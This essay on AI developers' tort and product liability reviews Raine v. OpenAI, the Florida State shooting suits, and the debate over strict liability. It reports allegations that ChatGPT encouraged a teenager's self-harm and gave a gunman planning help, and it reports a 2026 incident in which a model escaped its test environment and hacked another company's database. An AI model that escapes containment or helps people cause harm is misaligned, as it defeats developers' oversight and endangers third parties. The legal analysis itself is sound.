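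But a warning that does prevent injuries can change the risk-utility calculation. If a warning prevented one of the five injuries, the expected harm would fall to $16 million. A safeguard that stopped 60% of the remaining harm would then prevent $9.6 million of it but cost $11 million, so the company could reasonably leave it out.

The plaintiff also has to show that the user would have followed a proper warning. This is hard to prove, and a user who has died can't testify about it. Courts in some states therefore apply a heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan explains that this can get a plaintiff to the jury with fairly weak evidence of causation. The company can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the user had ignored similar warnings before.

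### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an article by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they allege that he started using ChatGPT as a study aid and that it later encouraged him to harm himself and even instructed him in how to do it. The Raines have yet to prove these allegations.

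The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, begins with four claims: strict liability for a design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, negligent design and negligent failure to warn. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines may still be able to pursue the negligence claims, as the families in the California social media cases were.

The Raines frame their design claim in terms of consumer expectations, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Their allegations would also fit a risk-utility argument. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports their complaints that ChatGPT failed to disengage and that designing for engagement conflicted with following safety protocols. A version that ended dangerous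 conversations would be an obvious alternative design, and under instruction 1204 OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits of its own design outweighed the risks.

Lawyers for seven other sets of plaintiffs described the allegations more broadly in a memorandum to the Superior Court of California. They said all eight suits they wanted the court to coordinate, including the Raines', alleged design defects and a failure to warn consumers. They blamed users' psychological dependency on features including ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human-like manner and its constant availability.

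Causation may be the hardest part of the case. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI alleged in its answer to the complaint that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. He thinks the evidence on causation in such cases could be very unclear, and that a plaintiff may need the heeding presumption or a similar rule to reach a jury.

The Raines opposed joining their case with the others, while OpenAI supported it. The court sided with OpenAI in February 2026, and the Raines' case became one of the twelve coordinated ChatGPT cases. Mondaq reported early in 2026 that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in *Raine*. Four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the organisation behind those suits expects them to join the same proceeding. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths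 Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that his father and other families were still suing OpenAI there on 1 December 2026.

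## What follows for frontier AI developers?

The suits against OpenAI mostly concern harm to one person or a few people. The RAND primer covers much larger disasters and concludes that AI developers already face considerable liability for them. That includes frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable foundation models. The risk is greatest for a developer that skips rigorous safety procedures or falls behind the leading practice in its industry.

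### Precautions and industry custom

In its key findings, *AI Liability* lists precautions a developer might take. The developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and train it further to limit unsafe behaviour. A developer that hosts the model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it. It can also protect the weights from theft, build in safeguards against misuse, and release the model in a way that makes those safeguards hard to remove.

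Tort law does not specifically require any of these steps, but courts usually treat skipping a common industry precaution as strong evidence of negligence, unless the developer did something comparably rigorous instead. According to the RAND analysis, this gives safety-minded companies an opportunity to help set the standard by which courts judge other developers, by publishing their procedures and getting industry bodies to adopt them.

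But outsiders have to know what the custom is. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain that many AI companies reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to check their claims or establish liability. A plaintiff can force the company she is suing to hand over documents, but she will find it harder to learn what its competitors do.

These findings are about tort law generally and fit negligence best, but some of the same precautions would matter in a product liability case. A safeguard that other companies use is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. Securing model weights is different because it is something the company does, not a feature of the chatbot that a customer uses. A developer could take every precaution on the list and still lose under the consumer expectations test, since that test does not depend on how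 careful the developer was.

### Misuse by third parties

A developer's liability for a criminal's use of its model depends largely on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and RAND's 2024 primer calls foreseeability a "pliable" concept. Developers publicly discuss the risk of misuse and build safeguards against it, so they can hardly claim they never considered it. They could argue that many of the feared kinds of misuse had never happened when the primer was published, but that argument is weaker now. Ramakrishnan lists help with cyberattacks on important public infrastructure among the harms that may already be occurring.

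Courts can also refuse to impose liability for foreseeable misuse. Car dealers know that some customers will drive dangerously, but courts have not made dealers check for valid driving licences, according to the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan cites. Judges make exceptions like this to protect ordinary commerce. Whether selling access to a chatbot deserves the same protection is a policy judgment, and judges in different states may well disagree.

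The suits over the shooting at Florida State University are an early test. A gunman killed two people there on 17 April 2025. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that the widow of one victim sued OpenAI after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*, her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. The last means giving something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver.

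OpenAI's spokesman said that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'*. Law360 reported that the company argued in court that it could not have known the gunman's plans. In arguing this, OpenAI describes the danger narrowly, as one man's secret intention. The plaintiffs would do better to describe it broadly, as the danger that some users will ask a chatbot for help with a shooting, and to argue that the company should watch for them. OpenAI's argument is strong if each of the gunman's questions looked innocent, but weaker if together they revealed a plan, because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and could have monitored the conversations.

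OpenAI also has a free speech defence. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court appears not to have ruled on these arguments by early December 2026.

One shooting has already led to several suits. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another in August. Florida has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, and a federal judge returned that case to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The state's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI (Rinkerman, 2026). A cyberattack with victims in every state could produce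 far more litigation, perhaps enough to bankrupt the developer.

### What product liability misses

Even if every state decided that AI models are products, a victim would still have to show that the developer had sold the model or distributed it commercially. Ramakrishnan argues that some serious risks arise even when the developer has done neither.

Theft is the clearest example. Suppose a gang breaks into a developer's servers, copies the weights of an unreleased model and uses the model to wreck a hospital's computers. The hospital has no good product claim against the developer, because the developer has not sold the model. But the hospital can sue for negligence, because a company's duty of care covers how it stores dangerous things as well as what it sells. The jury would decide whether the security was reasonable, given what a thief could do with the weights.

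The gang might instead intercept the weights while the developer is sending them to a business customer. This case may involve a sale, but the hospital's complaint is about the insecure transfer, and the model itself may have no defect. A negligence claim can address the transfer directly.

It is less clear whether product liability covers openly released models. A developer that lets anyone download its weights for free may not be distributing them commercially, and Ramakrishnan thinks product liability doesn't cover many such releases. It might still cover some, since a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services is a little like a shop handing out free samples. In a negligence case, the jury could consider the risks of publishing the weights whether or not anyone paid. After release, the developer can no longer monitor or correct the model, and malicious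 users can easily remove its safeguards. But independent researchers can study the model much more closely, which may make AI safer.

Developers also give selected outsiders private access to models. Anthropic, for example, released one powerful model to a limited group, including organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. If an unpaid tester used such access to break into a bank, the bank might be unable to show that the model was commercially distributed. It might also be unable to show that the model was defective, because the model may have worked as its developer intended. The bank's better claim would be that the developer was careless in choosing or supervising the tester.

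Finally, developers use their most powerful models inside their own companies, mainly to speed up AI research. Ramakrishnan describes an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped from a testing environment and hacked another company's online database. The incident resembles van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical case of the computer worm. The victim of such an escape could sue for negligent containment without showing that anyone had bought the model, but might have trouble recovering purely financial losses.

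Bills that define AI models as products would not fill these gaps unless they also removed the need for a sale or commercial distribution.

### The dispute over strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks victims who can sue for negligence will still lose too often. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. In a summary of his proposals, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also calls for wider use of punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant.

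One of Weil's arguments, which Ramakrishnan sets out in detail, is that causation can be hard to prove. Suppose a model gives a user dangerous advice, she is injured, and she proves that the developer did too little testing. She also has to prove that more testing would have prevented her injury, for instance because the developer would have found the problem and fixed it. She may be unable to prove this, because nobody can trace the advice through the model's weights.

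Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the usual rules would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The user could argue that testing is meant to catch advice like the advice she received. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen over five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

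These cases show that courts can help the user, but they don't guarantee that a court will. Judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong, and the developer holds much of that evidence. Strict liability would solve only part of the user's problem, because she would still have to prove that the model's advice caused her injury. The victims of a cyberattack would likewise still have to prove that the hacker had used this developer's model.

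Weil also argues that negligence law fails when no known precaution could have prevented the harm. If scientists cannot predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot say what the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have kept the model off the market. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Applying the same reasoning to a model seems sensible to me.

 

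A negligence claim has an advantage here over a design defect claim, because a delayed release would not count as an alternative design in a design defect claim. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI instead says that it tested the model thoroughly.

His main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that it would discourage useful features. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under such a rule, the developer would have to pay the full cost of the theft, but it earns only part of what the lessons are worth to honest students, so it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher. Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan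 doubts that a subsidy could be precise enough, since even a heavily subsidised developer would want to suppress the particular answers that might get it sued.

A narrower rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would avoid the problem of the programming teacher, but courts would have trouble adopting it. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and more developers are likely to build models with dangerous capabilities. A legislature could still adopt the rule.

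Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for especially alarming malfunctions. This would rarely penalise a careful developer, because such malfunctions are themselves strong evidence of negligence. It might cover a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information, but not one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a single rule. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm.

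### Incentives to investigate and disclose risks

Liability can also discourage a developer from learning about its own model. Suppose its safety team suspects that the model is good at helping criminals write malware. If tests confirm this, the developer can cite them as evidence of care. But a future plaintiff can use the same results to show that the developer knew about the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. A selfish developer might therefore prefer not to run the tests.

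Manufacturers of toxic substances have had similar incentives. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI, because regulators can make many other manufacturers test their products and report dangers. AI developers face much less regulation of this kind, although California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose some of their safety protocols.

Strict liability would not remove a developer's incentive to avoid learning about dangers, since evidence that it knew about a danger would still tend to increase the damages. Strict liability could also encourage riskier releases. When a developer hosts a model, its logs may show that a hacker used it. When the developer publishes the weights, there may be no such record, and the victims may be unable to prove which model the hacker used. This gives the developer a reason to publish under either rule, but under negligence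 it also has to worry that a jury will find the decision to publish careless.

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one alternative, which is to give developers immunity from liability if they accept independent audits and disclose their practices. Developers could then be open about risks without giving evidence to future plaintiffs. But injured people would lose their claims, so a legislature would need another way to compensate them, such as the no-fault schemes ARI also discusses.

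### Limited assets and advice to policymakers

The primer supports clarifying the liability rules partly because uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to neglect the risk of being sued. It also suggests considering minimum safety requirements for AI development that poses especially significant risks to national security or public welfare. Even clear liability rules may not influence a developer that dismisses serious risks because of its own unusual views. And a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may be too weak to make it take enough care.

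An example from Ramakrishnan can be used to calculate the effect. A company with $5 billion in assets is developing a model that could cause a $200 billion disaster. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the company can choose among three safety programmes. In the table, the expected harm is the risk multiplied by $200 billion, while the company's expected loss is the risk multiplied by $5 billion, the most it could lose.

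| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Its cost and the remaining expected harm total $400 million, compared with just over $1 billion for the advanced programme and $2 billion for the basic one. But under strict liability, a company that cares only about its own money will choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million, including its expected loss, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

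Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives companies a better incentive in this situation, because a careful company may escape liability altogether. On these figures, he is right if the company knows that a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. It can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme at $60 million. But if a jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

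A minimum safety requirement could make the company adopt the comprehensive programme, provided a regulator could enforce it before a disaster. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article ends with a call for this kind of regulation, in which government institutions or neutral experts would check that developers are properly investigating and reducing their models' risks.
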